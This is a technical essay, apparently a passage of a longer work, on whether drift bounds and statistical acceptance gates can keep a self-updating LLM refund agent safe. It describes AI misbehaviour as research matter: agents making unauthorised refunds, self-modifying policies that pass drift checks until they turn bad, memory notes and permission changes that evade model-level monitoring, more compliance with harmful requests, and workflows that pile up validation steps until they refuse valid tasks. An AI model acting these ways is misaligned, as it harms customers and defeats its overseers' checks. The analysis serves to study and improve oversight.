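Each token a language model generates is an action, so a single reply can have a horizon of thousands of steps. During reinforcement learning, developers often generate replies with one version of a model and use them to estimate how much an update would raise the average reward. The estimate adds up the effects of changing each token but ignores how earlier changes alter the text that later tokens follow. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the resulting error, which is the true improvement minus the estimated one.

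Let ε now be the largest total variation distance at any token, and let the reward lie between 0 and 1. In their derivation, changing the choice of one token shifts the expected reward by at most 2ε. By token t, the two versions' distributions over the preceding text differ by at most (t − 1)ε. Multiplying these limits, with another factor of 2, gives an error of at most 4(t − 1)ε² for token t, and the sum over all tokens is 2T(T − 1)ε². By Pinsker's inequality, ε² is at most δ/2, where δ is the largest KL(old‖new) at any token. The classical bound is therefore

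|error| ≤ T(T − 1)δ.

With 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001, this comes to about 1,677. Li and colleagues derive several tighter bounds for the same case.

| Bound | Information used besides δ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | 1,677 |
| Classical, with the distance between texts capped at 1 | None | 113.8 |
| KL summed along the text before applying Pinsker's inequality | None | 35.0 |
| KL for the whole reply | Whole-reply KL of 0.01 | 8.2 |
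| Total variation for the whole reply | Total variation of 0.005 per token and 0.05 for the whole reply | 4.1 |

The last two bounds don't follow from the per-token cap alone. A whole-reply KL of 0.01 averages about 0.0000024 per token, roughly a fortieth of the worst case.

A bound of 4.1 certifies an improvement only when the estimated improvement exceeds 4.1, and no real improvement can exceed 1, so the example does not support Li and colleagues' description of their guarantee as non-vacuous. With the same δ, shortening replies to 100 tokens brings the classical bound below 1, and shortening them to about 380 tokens does the same for the bound that gives 35.0 in the table.

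Li and colleagues propose Trust Region Masking, a training method that excludes a whole reply from an update if the KL at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. They tested it by training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems. A threshold of 0.05 on the largest KL, or 0.001 on the average, kept training stable, while a common method that clips each token's update made it less stable. Looser thresholds of 0.1 on the largest KL and 0.002 on the average worked only when used together. These results are useful evidence for the method, but the theorem cannot explain them, because a threshold of 0.05 is 500 times the δ in the example.

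### The probability of an event

The company wants to know how much an update can change the probability of a harm occurring at some point in the task. This is a simpler question than how large the error in estimated improvement is, which matters to someone choosing an update.

KL divergence suits this question because it adds up along a sequence. The log-ratio for a whole text is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. If customers respond to the same history in the same way under both versions, the probabilities of their messages cancel. KL(old‖new) for the whole task is therefore the sum, over all tokens, of the average KL at each token along the old version's texts. This sum is at most Tδ, and Pinsker's inequality gives

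change in the probability of any event ≤ √(Tδ/2) = √(4,096 × 0.0001/2) ≈ 0.45.

Since the reward lies between 0 and 1, its average can also change by at most 0.45, however badly the developers estimate the improvement. This bound grows with the square root of the horizon. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each token first and then adding the distances would give a bound of about 29, which is useless because the average reward can't change by more than 1.

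The log can omit histories that only the new version reaches, because the new version must first depart from a history that the old version also produces, and the sum includes that departure. If the new version's token probabilities differ from the old version's by 0.00001 in total variation, on average, at each of 1,000 points along the logged texts, at most 1% of new conversations can leave the old version's range, whatever happens afterwards.

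A bound of 0.45 is still far too loose for rare harms. If the old version makes an unauthorised refund in one task in a million, a total KL(old‖new) of 0.41 allows the new version to make one in about 34% of tasks. The same total for KL(new‖old) would allow about 4%. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that every event's probability changes by less than 0.01 over 4,096 tokens only if δ is at most about 0.00000005.

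Some models would fail such a test without any update. A mixture-of-experts model passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Li and colleagues explain that rounding can change which ones it selects, so a token with probability 0.9 in the software that generates replies can have a probability of about 0.001 in the training software. The KL divergence at that token is then at least 5.9, about 59,000 times the δ in the example.

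### Average and worst-case drift

Li and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.10 that no function of the whole-reply KL can bound the largest KL at a single token. Suppose the old and new versions differ after only one history, which occurs with probability p under the old version, and that the KL divergence there is 1. The whole-reply KL is then p, which can be as small as we like, while the largest single-token KL remains 1.

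For the refund agent, this history might be a customer claiming that a named manager made them a promise. If it comes up once in a million conversations, a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly miss it. The new version could treat the claim quite differently and still have an average drift of about one in a million.

Li and colleagues conclude that controlling only the average is insufficient. That is true for the bounds in their table, each of which uses the largest drift at any token. However, Qi and colleagues prove another bound on the error in estimated improvement,

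|error| ≤ 4 × (total variation distances summed along the old version's replies and averaged over those replies),

for rewards between 0 and 1. If the total variation distance at the one rare history is 0.5, this bound is 0.000002. Over 4,096 tokens, the classical bound for the same pair of versions is about 8.4 million.

A cap on average drift over the old version's conversations can therefore limit harm if customers behave as before. If they learn that a manager's name works, the rare history can become common, and only a cap that covers the claim itself would help. Trust Region Masking checks the largest drift in each sampled reply, but it can't check a history that never appears in the sample.

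### Dynamics that stretch or shrink differences

Total variation is a poor measure for some physical actions. If the old version always turns a wheel by 0.500 degrees and the new one by 0.501, the total variation distance between their actions is 1, the maximum, even though the car moves almost the same way. For such systems, engineers usually measure the distance between the resulting states.

Let x be the state, such as a car's position and speed, and let u be the action, or control. Suppose a fixed rule f gives the next state and satisfies

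|f(x, u) − f(x′, u′)| ≤ L_x |x − x′| + L_u |u − u′|.

Here L_x limits how much one step can stretch an existing difference in state, and L_u limits the effect of a difference in control. Start both versions in the same state and let their controls differ by at most e at every step. After one step the states differ by at most L_u e. After two steps the limit is L_u e + L_x L_u e, since the first difference has been through the dynamics once. After T steps, the difference in state is at most

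L_u (1 + L_x + L_x² + … + L_x^(T − 1)) e.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive this bound for their car. With L_u = 1 and e = 0.001, the result depends heavily on L_x.

| Steps | L_x = 0.9 | L_x = 1 | L_x = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0065 | 0.01 | 0.016 |
| 50 | 0.0099 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.10 | 138 |

When L_x is below 1, the dynamics are contracting, so old differences fade and the total never exceeds L_u e/(1 − L_x). When L_x is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. For example, if overpaying customers by a dollar today leads them to ask for $1.10 more tomorrow, and the same pattern repeats each day, the refund agent has an L_x of 1.1 for the amounts customers request.

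The bound can be much larger for another party who reacts to the agent. In the car simulation, the bound on the change in the pedestrian's path is the bound on the car's change multiplied by a sum of powers of the pedestrian's own constant. If every relevant constant is 1, a control change of 0.001 can move the car by 0.1 after 100 steps, but the bound for the pedestrian is about 10.

The derivation assumes that each version follows a fixed list of controls. Most agents react to what they observe, so a difference in state also changes their later actions. If the old version's control has Lipschitz constant K in the state, and the new version's control differs from it by at most e in any state, the growth factor becomes L_x + L_u K. With L_x = 0.9, L_u = 1 and K = 0.2, the factor rises from 0.9 to 1.1, so the bound on the difference in state grows exponentially with the number of steps instead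 of levelling off.

The real behaviour may be much better, because a controller's reactions can cancel differences. The Lipschitz calculation adds the sizes of the two effects without their signs, so steadying and destabilising reactions of the same size give the same result.

### An unstable loop with no measured drift

Suppose an agent has to hold a quantity x at zero, and that each step follows

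next x = 0.5x + u.

Without any control, x halves at every step. The old version sets u = −0.6x, so the next value is −0.1x and any disturbance dies out almost immediately. The new version sets u = 0.6x, so the next value is 1.1x.

If the old version has kept x at exactly zero, its log contains only that state. Both versions output u = 0 there, so the measured drift is zero. If something then pushes x to 0.001, the old version removes the disturbance within a few steps, but under the new version x reaches about 13.8 after 100 steps.

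Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this type of failure can defeat learning from recorded behaviour even in very stable systems. In their problems, disturbances fade exponentially both when the system runs without control and when the expert controls it. The learner sees n recorded runs and does not know the dynamics. It can keep its average error on the expert's states below a constant times some small number ε_n. But any learner restricted to simple policies will, on at least one problem in the family, have an expected extra cost in use of at least a constant times

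min(1.05^H ε_n, 1/(ML²)),

where H is the horizon and M and L limit how sharply the policy can bend and change. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. A simple policy here is smooth, has no memory, and adds only noise that doesn't depend on the state.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other, and the recordings do not contain enough information to show which system is real. A learner that imitates well will therefore destabilise one of the two systems. It could avoid this by doing nothing, but then it would not be imitating the expert.

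In the company's case, the old version takes the expert's place. The theorem concerns the worst problem in a family that Simchowitz and colleagues designed to be difficult, so it does not imply that updates usually have this effect. But it rules out a general guarantee based only on the two versions acting similarly in the states the old version visits, even when both the environment and the old version are stable.

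A guarantee is possible if someone can show that the new version and its environment are stable together. Suppose the effect of a disturbance after t steps is at most Cρ^t times its original size, with ρ below 1, and the new policy has Lipschitz constant L. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most

C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) × (total difference in action along the old version's runs),

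for costs between 0 and 1 per step that have a Lipschitz constant of 1. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, the factor is 30 for any horizon. Checking stability requires some knowledge of the dynamics, which a drift measurement does not supply.

More varied recordings can also help. If the log in the example covered values of x from −1 to 1 evenly, the two versions' controls would differ by 0.6 on average, and the company would notice. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a result of this kind for smooth experts that steady the system, provided their recorded runs are spread out enough. But if the system can be unstable without control, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

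They also tested learned controllers on one of the difficult stable systems. Ordinary imitation accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time helped further. Doing nothing eventually outperformed every learned controller, because its errors were larger at first but did not accumulate.

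### Guarantees that do not depend on the horizon

Foster and colleagues reach a much more favourable conclusion about imitation. They study a learner that chooses, from N candidate policies, the one that gives the expert's recorded actions the highest probability. If one of the candidates is the expert's own policy, that policy is deterministic, and the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R, the learner's expected loss of reward is at most about

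R ln(N)/n

after n recorded runs. The horizon does not appear.

The dependence on H can return through either R or N. If each of the H steps has a reward of up to 1, then R = H and the bound grows linearly with H. If the learner also needs a separate rule for each step, the number of combinations of rules grows exponentially with H, so ln(N) contributes another factor of H and the bound becomes quadratic. Foster and colleagues prove that when the expert's actions are random, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case for total rewards between 0 and H.

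This result differs from the exponential one mainly in how it measures closeness. Foster and colleagues compare probability distributions over entire runs. A small distance between these distributions means most runs are effectively the same from start to finish, so the measure already accounts for the horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues measure the numerical distance between actions on the expert's states, so small differences can still grow.

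A learner can often get close to an expert in total variation distance when actions are discrete, such as tokens, but this may be impossible when actions are continuous. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which n samples are enough to learn a function to within an average error of 1/n, yet the probability of predicting its exact value is zero. If the expert is deterministic, the total variation distance between learner and expert is then 1.

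Continuous actions don't always make the loss of reward grow with task length. Foster and colleagues trained imitators on a simulated two-legged walker, which has continuous actions, and on an Atari game, which has discrete ones. With total reward on a fixed scale, longer tasks did not increase the loss in either case. Their results on small language tasks were broadly consistent with this but less clear-cut.

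The refund agent writes text, so the company can use the stronger measure, KL divergence. It should cap the divergence for a whole conversation, so that the limit on how much any event's probability can change doesn't depend on the conversation's length. With a cap of 0.0002, that limit is 0.01. If the company applies the cap to each token instead, the limit is 0.01 for one token but reaches 1 at 10,000 tokens, which allows any change in probability.

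### Bounding the states an agent visits

Another option is to compare where the two versions end up. An agent's occupancy measure gives the share of its time that it spends in each state, averaged over tasks. For a task of T steps, the occupancy of state s is

m(s) = (1/T) Σ P(state at step t is s).

If each state has a cost c(s) between 0 and 1, the average cost per step is Σ m(s)c(s). By the same argument as for a single reply, with states in place of replies, this average can change by at most the total variation distance between the two occupancy measures. The bound has no compounding factor because the occupancy measure already reflects every earlier action.

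This comparison can detect differences between versions that don't show up in action drift. In the example with zero measured drift, a trial with small disturbances would show x staying near zero under the old version and moving away under the new one. Conversely, if an update makes the refund agent greet customers differently but leaves every order in the same state as before, the action drift is large but the occupancy of order states doesn't change.

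To get the new version's occupancy measure, the company has to run it with real customers or in a simulation whose customers react realistically. The company also has to choose what counts as a state. If the records distinguish only open, refunded and refused orders, an update could replace authorised refunds with unauthorised ones without changing any occupancy. Recording whether each refund was authorised would solve this, but someone would have to judge them.

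Averaging over time also hides brief events. In a 100-step task, a harmful state that lasts for one step has an occupancy of only 0.01, even if it occurs in every task. A cap of 0.01 on the distance between occupancy measures would therefore allow that harm to go from never happening to happening in every task. The company could reduce this by treating "an unauthorised refund has occurred" as a state that persists until the end of the task, but a refund on the last step would still add only 0.01.

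## Accumulation over many updates

The argument's fifth premise is that the small bounds the company gets each night also limit how far the agent can move from its launch version.

### Adding up the bounds

Fix a request and the conversation before it. Let P₀ be the launched version's distribution over replies, and let P₁ to P_K be the distributions after each of the next K updates. For any event A,

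P_K(A) − P₀(A) = Σ (P_i(A) − P_{i−1}(A)),

because the intermediate terms cancel. Each term in the sum is at most the total variation distance between two neighbouring versions. If A is the event whose probability rose most, the left side is the total variation distance between the first and last versions, so

TV(P_K, P₀) ≤ Σ TV(P_i, P_{i−1}).

Let κ_i be the cap on KL(P_i‖P_{i−1}). Pinsker's inequality limits each distance to √(κ_i/2), which gives the theorem in Zou and Donz:

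TV(P_K, P₀) ≤ Σ √(κ_i/2).

The company's cap of 0.0002 allows 0.01 per update, so the cumulative limit reaches 1 after 100 updates. With nightly updates, the bound becomes vacuous in a little over three months.

For a rare harm, the company can get a tighter limit by repeating the earlier calculation for KL(new‖old) each night, starting from the highest rate possible after the night before. The table starts from a rate of one unauthorised refund in a million.

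| Updates | Theorem's limit on the rise in probability | Highest rate the KL caps allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.000063 |
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.0042 |
| 30 | 0.30 | about 0.08 |
| 100 | 1 | about 0.70 |

At the limit for seven updates, the agent would make about 83 unauthorised refunds a day.

A likelihood-ratio bound of 2 was the strictest of the four caps for a single update, but it lets the rate of harm double every night. The permitted rate is only 128 in a million after a week, but after 20 nights the bound allows the harm to happen every time. To limit the increase to one doubling over 100 updates, the company would have to hold each update's ratio to about 1.007.

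### Drift that adds up and drift that cancels

These figures are upper limits, and an agent may stay far below them. Suppose the launched version approves a claim with probability 0.50, and each update moves that probability by 0.01. If every move is upward, approval is certain after 50 updates. If the moves alternate between up and down, the probability stays within 0.01 of 0.50. If each move is up or down at random, the typical distance from 0.50 after K updates is 0.01√K, or 0.1 after 100 updates. The theorem gives the same limit in all of these cases because it adds the sizes of the changes and ignores their directions.

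When the same score selects every update, the updates are more likely to change the agent's behaviour in the same direction. If customers give high ratings to an agent that pays readily, each night's selection favours a version that pays a little more readily.

Direction also affects how much damage a single update does. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, consider an agent that no small change could improve on its old tasks. It takes a small step −ηg to improve on a new task, where g is the gradient of the new task's loss and η is the step size. Its loss on the old tasks then rises by approximately

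(η²/2) gᵀHg,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. For example, if the old loss is ½(100x² + y²) and the agent starts at zero, moving x by 0.1 costs 0.5, but moving y by 0.1 costs only 0.005. The two updates are equally large, and one does 100 times as much harm.

The company can check whether its nightly changes have cancelled out by comparing the current version directly with the one it launched. Total variation suits this comparison better than KL divergence, which grows with the square of the distance when the distance is small. Ten updates in the same direction, each with a KL divergence of 0.0002, can produce a divergence of about 0.02 between the launched and current versions, which is ten times the sum of the individual divergences.

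### Anchors and allowances

With a fixed anchor, the company measures each new version's distance from the one it launched. If it caps that distance at 0.05, no event's probability can move more than 0.05 from its value at launch, however many updates follow. The cap also limits improvement. If the launched agent resolves 70% of the logged requests, no permitted successor can resolve more than 75%.

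Zou and Donz use a fixed anchor as a soft constraint. Their objective for an agent that learns while solving a problem subtracts a multiple of the distance between the agent's initial and final states, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh the penalty. They also require a stored copy of the earlier state so that operators can restore it, but point out that restoring it doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The company could reinstall the launched version in minutes, but would still have to recover any refunds already paid.

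With a moving anchor, drift is measured from a more recent version of the agent instead of the launched version. If the company caps drift at 0.05 from the anchor and moves the anchor every month, total drift can reach 0.05n after n months, so after 20 months the guarantee no longer limits the total. The agent can keep improving or keep getting worse. Moving the anchor is easier to defend if the company has gathered new evidence that the new anchor behaves well, which an automatic schedule does not provide.

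*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a system, SEA, with both kinds of anchor. SEA leaves its language model unchanged and adjusts how often it gives the model each of several strategy instructions. It reports the KL divergence of these frequencies from a reference policy, called a magnet, that it refreshes at regular intervals. Sengupta cites work by Wang and colleagues in which refreshing the magnet lets training reach the solution of the original problem, while training with a fixed magnet settles on a compromise between that solution and the magnet.

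SEA also learns a model of which instructions work better and compares it with a fixed anchor. The coding runs had no held-out human preferences, so they used a neutral model that scores every instruction equally as the anchor. Sengupta acknowledges that staying close to this anchor prevents drift from neutrality, which is different from preventing drift from what people want.

The company could also keep comparing neighbouring versions but reduce the distance it allows each time. If update k may move the agent by at most 0.01/k², the total over any number of updates stays below

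0.01 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = 0.01 × π²/6 ≈ 0.016.

| Distance allowed at update k | Total after 10 updates | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 | vacuous |
| 0.01/k | 0.029 | 0.052 | 0.075 |
| 0.01/k² | 0.0155 | 0.0163 | 0.0164 |

The 0.01/k² schedule limits total improvement, as a fixed anchor does, and the first ten updates can use 94% of the allowance. The 0.01/k schedule has no finite total, but ten years of nightly updates would add up to only about 0.09. The difference between a finite and an infinite total may therefore matter less for a company than it does in the theory.

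Both schedules soon become impossible to check. Under 0.01/k², the hundredth update may move the agent by at most 10⁻⁶. Guaranteeing this through Pinsker's inequality requires a KL divergence below 2 × 10⁻¹², but Thinking Machines Lab measured a divergence of about 10⁻³ between two pieces of software running the same model. A fixed anchor with a cap of 0.05 requires a divergence below 5 × 10⁻³, which is larger than that difference.

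### Self-modification by imperfect agents

A rational agent might not need an outside limit, because it might refuse changes that would make it worse by its own standards. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* proved a result of this kind for perfectly rational agents that judge possible futures by their current goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens when the agent is slightly imperfect.

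In their model, the agent chooses an action in the world and the policy it will follow at the next step. It does this at every step and receives a utility between 0 and 1 each time. Utility s steps ahead is multiplied by γ^s, with γ below 1, so total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99. Utility and the environment's responses depend only on actions in the world, so changing policy carries no direct reward or penalty.

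Tětek and colleagues bound how much future utility each kind of imperfect agent can be losing after t steps, measured from that point on.

| Imperfection | What is bounded | Largest loss at step t |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect optimisation | The shortfall from the best possible total, judged at the start, is at most ε | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)) |
| Wrong utility function | Utility per step is off by at most ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) |
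| Wrong beliefs | Predictions are within ε in total variation | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) |
| Too much impatience | The agent's γ is lower than the correct one | Depends on the two values of γ, but not on t |

Only imperfect optimisation allows the loss to grow with time. Discounted to the first step, a loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1)δ, so an agent whose total shortfall is at most ε can lose up to ε/γ^(t−1) at step t. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.027 at step 101 and 1.5 at step 501, and it reaches the maximum possible loss of 100 at about step 917. The limit grows faster with heavier discounting, and with γ = 0.9 it reaches the maximum possible loss after about 67 steps.

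The proof that this can happen uses a sequence of policies and two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. Each policy takes the good action and installs the next policy, until step 918, when the policies switch to the bad action forever. The first policy still counts as nearly optimal because its discounting gives little weight to what happens that far ahead.

A drift check that compared only actions in the world would measure no change for 917 steps and then the largest possible change, which a company that enforced its cap could block. The check could not give any earlier warning, because until then the sequence takes the same actions as one that never turns bad. The two sequences differ only in which policies they will install later.

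The other imperfections can still cause large losses. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the agent's beliefs gives a bound on the loss of 99.5 out of a possible 100, and in the example that Tětek and colleagues construct, the agent loses about two-thirds of the available utility. Such a loss doesn't grow as the agent modifies itself, because it would occur even without self-modification.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim every imperfect optimiser will deteriorate. They also assume that the agent can change itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. The growth depends on judging the agent only once, at the start. If every version had to come within ε of the best possible future from the point it had reached, the loss at that point could never exceed ε. To apply this to a real agent, someone would have to test each new version's long-run performance.

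### Erosion in self-evolving agents

Yu and colleagues tested whether agents based on language models lose old abilities as they adapt to new tasks. For each of four evolving components (the agent's workflow, skill library, model weights and memory), they compared ordinary evolution with a version that penalised or discouraged changes to whatever had supported earlier tasks.

The workflow experiment used τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The researchers built one workflow on simple tasks, then evolved two copies on complex ones, one with the constraint and one without. With GPT-5.1 rewriting the workflow, the constrained copy ended with an average score of 52.8% on the simple tasks, compared with 41.8% for the unconstrained copy. It also scored higher on the complex tasks, at 33.4% compared with 23.9%, so in this case limiting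 change did not hold back improvement.

The ordinary workflow got worse through changes that each looked sensible. When a complex task failed, the optimiser often added another validation step. These steps accumulated over many revisions until the workflow rejected valid but slightly unusual actions, or stopped work on tasks it could have completed. The changes all moved the workflow in the same direction, as in the worst case of the cumulative theorem.

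| Component | Tasks | Advantage of constrained evolution, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow, GPT-5.1 | Simple customer-service tasks | 11.0 |
| Workflow, GPT-5 nano | Simple customer-service tasks | 8.9 |
| Skill library | Three areas of mathematics | 0.3 to 2.6 |
| Model weights | Three medical subjects | 0.1 to 1.4 |

For memory, the constraint reduced the average loss on old tasks from 2.3% to 0.7%.

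The table compares the two methods' scores after evolution, so it shows how much the constraint helped, not necessarily how much the ordinary agent lost. Yu and colleagues also report that scores on algebra and anatomy kept falling as ordinary evolution moved to later subjects. Many of the differences are small, and some of the test sets may also be small. For example, the two GPT-5.1 scores on the simple airline tasks, 57.1% and 64.3%, would be consistent with 8 and 9 successes out of 14.

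The methods also differ in their anchors. The general formula and the experiment on weights both penalise distance from the previous state, so the anchor moves with each update. The workflow experiment instead used a fixed anchor, reminding the optimiser of objectives and constraints from the original workflow. It showed the largest benefit, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the anchor.

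### Gates that test performance

A drift bound can reject a harmless update, such as one that only changes how the agent greets customers. If the old version never used the new greeting, KL(new‖old) is infinite, even though the agent's refund decisions stay the same. Several researchers have proposed accepting or rejecting updates based on their effect on performance instead.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* keeps the idea of limiting change but measures it in reward, a score between 0 and 1 for each task. The change to the greeting would count as zero. Let Z be the share of the current agent's attempts that fail. Let L be the update's contribution to average reward from tasks weighted by how often the agent fails them, and let D be the average size of the change in reward on tasks weighted by how often it succeeds. If D is at most δ, then

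gain in average reward ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ.

If 20% of tasks fail and δ = 0.02, an update that adds 0.05 to average reward through the failed tasks raises the average by at least 0.034 overall.

The company can only estimate these quantities, so the paper's Two-Gate rule allows for errors in all of them. It accepts an update if the estimate of L is at least τ, the estimate of D is at most δ, and

τ − ε_L − (1 − Z + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0,

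where Z is now the estimated failure rate and each ε is the possible error in one estimate. With τ = 0.05 and every error at 0.01, the left side is about 0.016, so the rule can accept updates. With every error at 0.02 it is slightly negative, and the rule accepts nothing. The required precision is expensive. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, estimating one average score to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,000 tasks, nearly twice the company's test set.

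Each accepted update has a small probability of falling short of its guaranteed gain. If these probabilities add up to at most 5%, then with 95% confidence the total gain is at least the sum of the guaranteed gains. Over 100 updates, splitting the 5% equally would give each test an error probability of 0.05%. The updates don't have to be independent, but the company needs fresh reference data after every acceptance. If the distribution of users' tasks changes over time, a further theorem subtracts the accumulated total variation shift from the guaranteed gain.

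The guarantee for average reward doesn't carry over to individual tasks. The paper also bounds the average size of the change in reward per task since the start, counting gains and losses alike. With the numbers above, a starting reward of 0.8 and a failure rate that stays at 20%, each accepted update adds about 0.21 to this bound, which is too loose to rule anything out after four updates. The company could therefore be certain that average reward had risen while knowing very little about how reward had changed for any particular kind of request.

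The Two-Gate rule also stops accepting updates as the agent's average reward nears the maximum. It treats the whole of δ as a possible loss, and near the maximum no gain can be large enough to cover that loss. With δ = 0.02 and a failure rate of 5%, the rule can't accept any update once average reward reaches 0.981, and this limit is lower after allowing for errors. The paper proposes another rule that uses evidence of each candidate's actual losses and can accept updates above that limit.

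Sengupta proposes a gate that lets the company check results as they arrive. It uses an anytime-valid test, which keeps its stated error rate whenever someone stops the test, while an ordinary statistical test loses its rate if someone checks after every task and stops as soon as the result looks good. SEA's gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and computes an anytime-valid lower limit on the gain. It subtracts an allowance for the possibility that deploying the update will change the tasks, and accepts the update if the result is no worse than a set tolerance.

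The gate's k-th test gets a share of the total error budget proportional to

1/(k log²(k + 1)).

These shares have a finite total, so the budget covers any number of tests. This resembles the shrinking allowance for drift, but here the budget limits the probability of a mistake, not how far the agent may improve. Later tests need more evidence because their shares are smaller. The hundredth test's share of the error probability is about 1/4,400 of the first's. Since the evidence needed grows roughly with the logarithm of that factor, a total budget of 5% would require only about 3.4 times as much data for the hundredth test as for the first.

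SEA's published coding results do not test this gate. Sengupta left it out of the live runs because it took too long, and tested a version of it for choosing between patches in simulations. Sengupta says it is an open question whether the guarantee survives when the agent proposes its own updates and changes its own tasks. The allowance for changed tasks requires a known limit on how strongly the tasks respond to an update. The gate may also reject every update indefinitely.

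Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, argue that controlling the probability of accepting even one bad update is too strict. Their gate, TRUST, instead controls the false evolution rate, the expected share of accepted updates that lower the true average score by at least a set tolerance.

TRUST tests an update by betting, on each validation task, that the update is acceptable. The stake starts at 1, and TRUST accepts the update if the stake reaches 1/α before the validation tasks run out. If the update is unacceptable, the expected stake never exceeds 1, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

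The value of α depends on the remaining budget and on how many updates TRUST has already accepted. With a budget of 30% over 30 rounds, an equal split starts α at 0.01, so the stake must grow a hundredfold before TRUST accepts an update. After one acceptance, α rises to 0.02 and a fiftyfold gain is enough, because another mistake would now be a smaller share of the accepted updates. A language model can shift more of the budget towards candidates that look promising, and the guarantee holds even if the model's judgement is poor.

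Reused validation tasks that helped shape earlier versions can make later ones look better than they are. TRUST's guarantee assumes that this bias stays below a chosen number, but Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right number from data.

They compared five gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two language models. They ran each setting for 30 rounds with each of five random seeds. The greedy gate accepts any update with a higher validation score. PACE controls the error rate separately in each round, and the two SGM gates control the probability of accepting at least one bad update across all rounds. The table shows averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model.

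| Gate | Final gain, in percentage points | Accepted updates that did not improve the agent | Largest fall from an earlier peak, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 4.96 |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0 |
| SGM, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 0.05 |

TRUST avoided most of the greedy gate's mistakes and ended slightly ahead of it on average, although the greedy gate gained more in two of the six settings. TRUST accepted only 11% to 21% of the updates that would have helped. The SGM gates accepted three updates in total across all runs, which is a poor sign for SEA's gate because it builds on the same method.

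The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. Gao and colleagues set the budget at 30% and the tolerance at 0.10, so an update that lowers the average score by 0.09 doesn't count as a false evolution. Five such updates would lower the score by 0.45 and leave the false evolution rate at zero. Small losses can therefore accumulate under this gate, just as small drifts can under a moving anchor. A separate theorem on the final gain does subtract these tolerated losses.

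All of these gates use an average score, so they are poor at detecting rare harms. Suppose unauthorised refunds rose from one in a million requests to one in 10,000, and each one lowered the score for that request from 1 to 0. The average score would fall by about 0.0001. A test on 200 requests would have about a 98% chance of containing no unauthorised refund and therefore missing the change. Even if the company could measure the fall exactly, a tolerance of 0.10 would permit it.

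## Changes the measurement does not cover

The argument's sixth premise is that the measured function includes everything that can change. For the refund agent, that means the model, the prompt, the memory, the tools and the update procedure. The tools include the code that calls them and the permissions they hold. On any given day, everything except the update procedure determines what the agent does:

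action = F(request; model, prompt, memory, tools).

The update procedure determines what the agent will be the next day:

next version = U(current version, the day's conversations).

The formal definitions in Shao and colleagues and in Chen and colleagues list similar parts but keep the update procedure separate from the agent. The definition here includes that procedure because an agent that can edit its own code may be able to edit the procedure too.

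### A new note and a new permission

Suppose one night the agent leaves its model and prompt unchanged but adds a note to its memory that customers with damaged parcels give five stars when refunded at once. Whenever a customer mentions damage, the agent retrieves the note, and the model reads it along with the request. The note raises the probability that the model approves a certain doubtful claim from 0.30 to 0.80.

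The model's drift is exactly zero on every possible input, including those in the log, because it computes the same function of its input text as before. But that text now contains the note, and the deployed agent's total variation distance on that claim is at least 0.5.

Even comparing the whole agent's replies can miss a change in permissions. Suppose the refund tool rejects any refund above $100 unless an employee approves it, and an update raises the limit to $500. When a customer asks for $400, both versions of the agent write the same command, but the old tool rejects it and the new one pays the refund. To detect this, the company has to compare what the commands do, for example by running them on a copy of the database.

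Experiments suggest that these routes matter in practice. The coding agent that became less likely to refuse harmful requests after storing strategies also carried out more of them, and the success rate of such requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Shao and colleagues found that agents created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases, and failed to reject malicious external tools in nearly 93%. The amount of memory added is a poor predictor of its effect. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that biased memories consistently degraded tool use in every model tested, while neutral memories had little effect.

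### Memory as part of the input

The company can instead measure the whole agent. It can load the new model, prompt, memory and tools together, replay the 10,000 requests, and compare the resulting actions with those of the complete anchor, including its memory. The earlier bounds then apply with the same proofs, because they need only two probability distributions over actions.

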